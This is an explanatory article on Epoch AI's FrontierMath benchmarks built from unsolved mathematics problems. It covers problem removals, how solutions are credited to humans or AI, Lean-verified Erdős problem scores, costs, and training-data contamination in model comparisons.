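A test made of problems that nobody has solved can't saturate at the level of human experts, and it needs no judges if a computer can check the solutions. Epoch AI runs two such tests in mathematics.

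The first, Open Problems, uses a custom program to check each problem's solution. The change log on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page shows some of the upkeep this requires. By the end of July 2026, the set had 50 problems, and Epoch had removed two because their checking programs might miss correct solutions. In September it removed another because it was no longer confident that a counterexample small enough to check existed. The highest achievable score on such a set is therefore unknown. The main expense is paying the mathematicians who write the problems and the checking programs.

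Epoch also removed a few problems as not important enough. One was a hypergraph problem that appears to be the first in the set an AI solved. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported that the mathematician who contributed it expected a solution to be publishable in a standard specialist journal. Judging importance after an AI has succeeded can bias the count against AI, though Epoch may be right that this problem fell short. Another rule can bias the count in AI's favor. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that if someone proves a problem has no solution, Epoch counts it as solved when the proof came mainly from AI and removes it when the proof came mainly from people.

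It can also be hard to decide whether to credit a solution to humans or AI. When a team solved a problem about the Mathieu group M23 in August, one member said it would be practically impossible to separate the human ideas from the AI's. Epoch first marked it as a human solution, then in September introduced a "human + AI" label for such cases. A change in labels like this could alter the count of AI solutions even if the mathematics stayed the same.

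The second set, from *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), is more tightly controlled. It contains 68 of the 652 problems that were still open on Bloom's website, all posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

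Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first scores. Astra solved 2 of 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. With scores this low, the test separates models as poorly as a saturated one, because two successes against none is not a significant difference and the four zeros can't be ranked. The full run cost about $20,000. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's count to five problems and the total cost to over $220,000.

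A low score may also reflect how much work it takes to write proofs in Lean. An earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematics but 1.2 million lines in Lean, largely because the Lean version had to include a proof of a deep result that the paper could cite.

Even these problems are being solved quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the set, 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October, two months after the launch. Many came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. None of the models tested by then had training data recent enough to contain the solutions, but later models will.

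Epoch plans to exclude problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. This is fair to the newest model but discards older models' successes. If Epoch removes all 17 problems, Astra's score in the official run drops from 3% to zero on the remaining 51, because both problems it solved are among those removed. If the earlier models all score zero, an evaluator can't link the new scores to the old ones.

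Epoch also expects failures to stay informative, because a newer model that can't solve a problem an older one solved is presumably weaker at mathematics. But one failed attempt is weak evidence of that, since Astra itself solved problem 548 in only one of three attempts and problem 1 in two of four. Giving each model four to six attempts at the solved problems would make the comparison much fairer, but would cost up to $1,800 per problem for each model.
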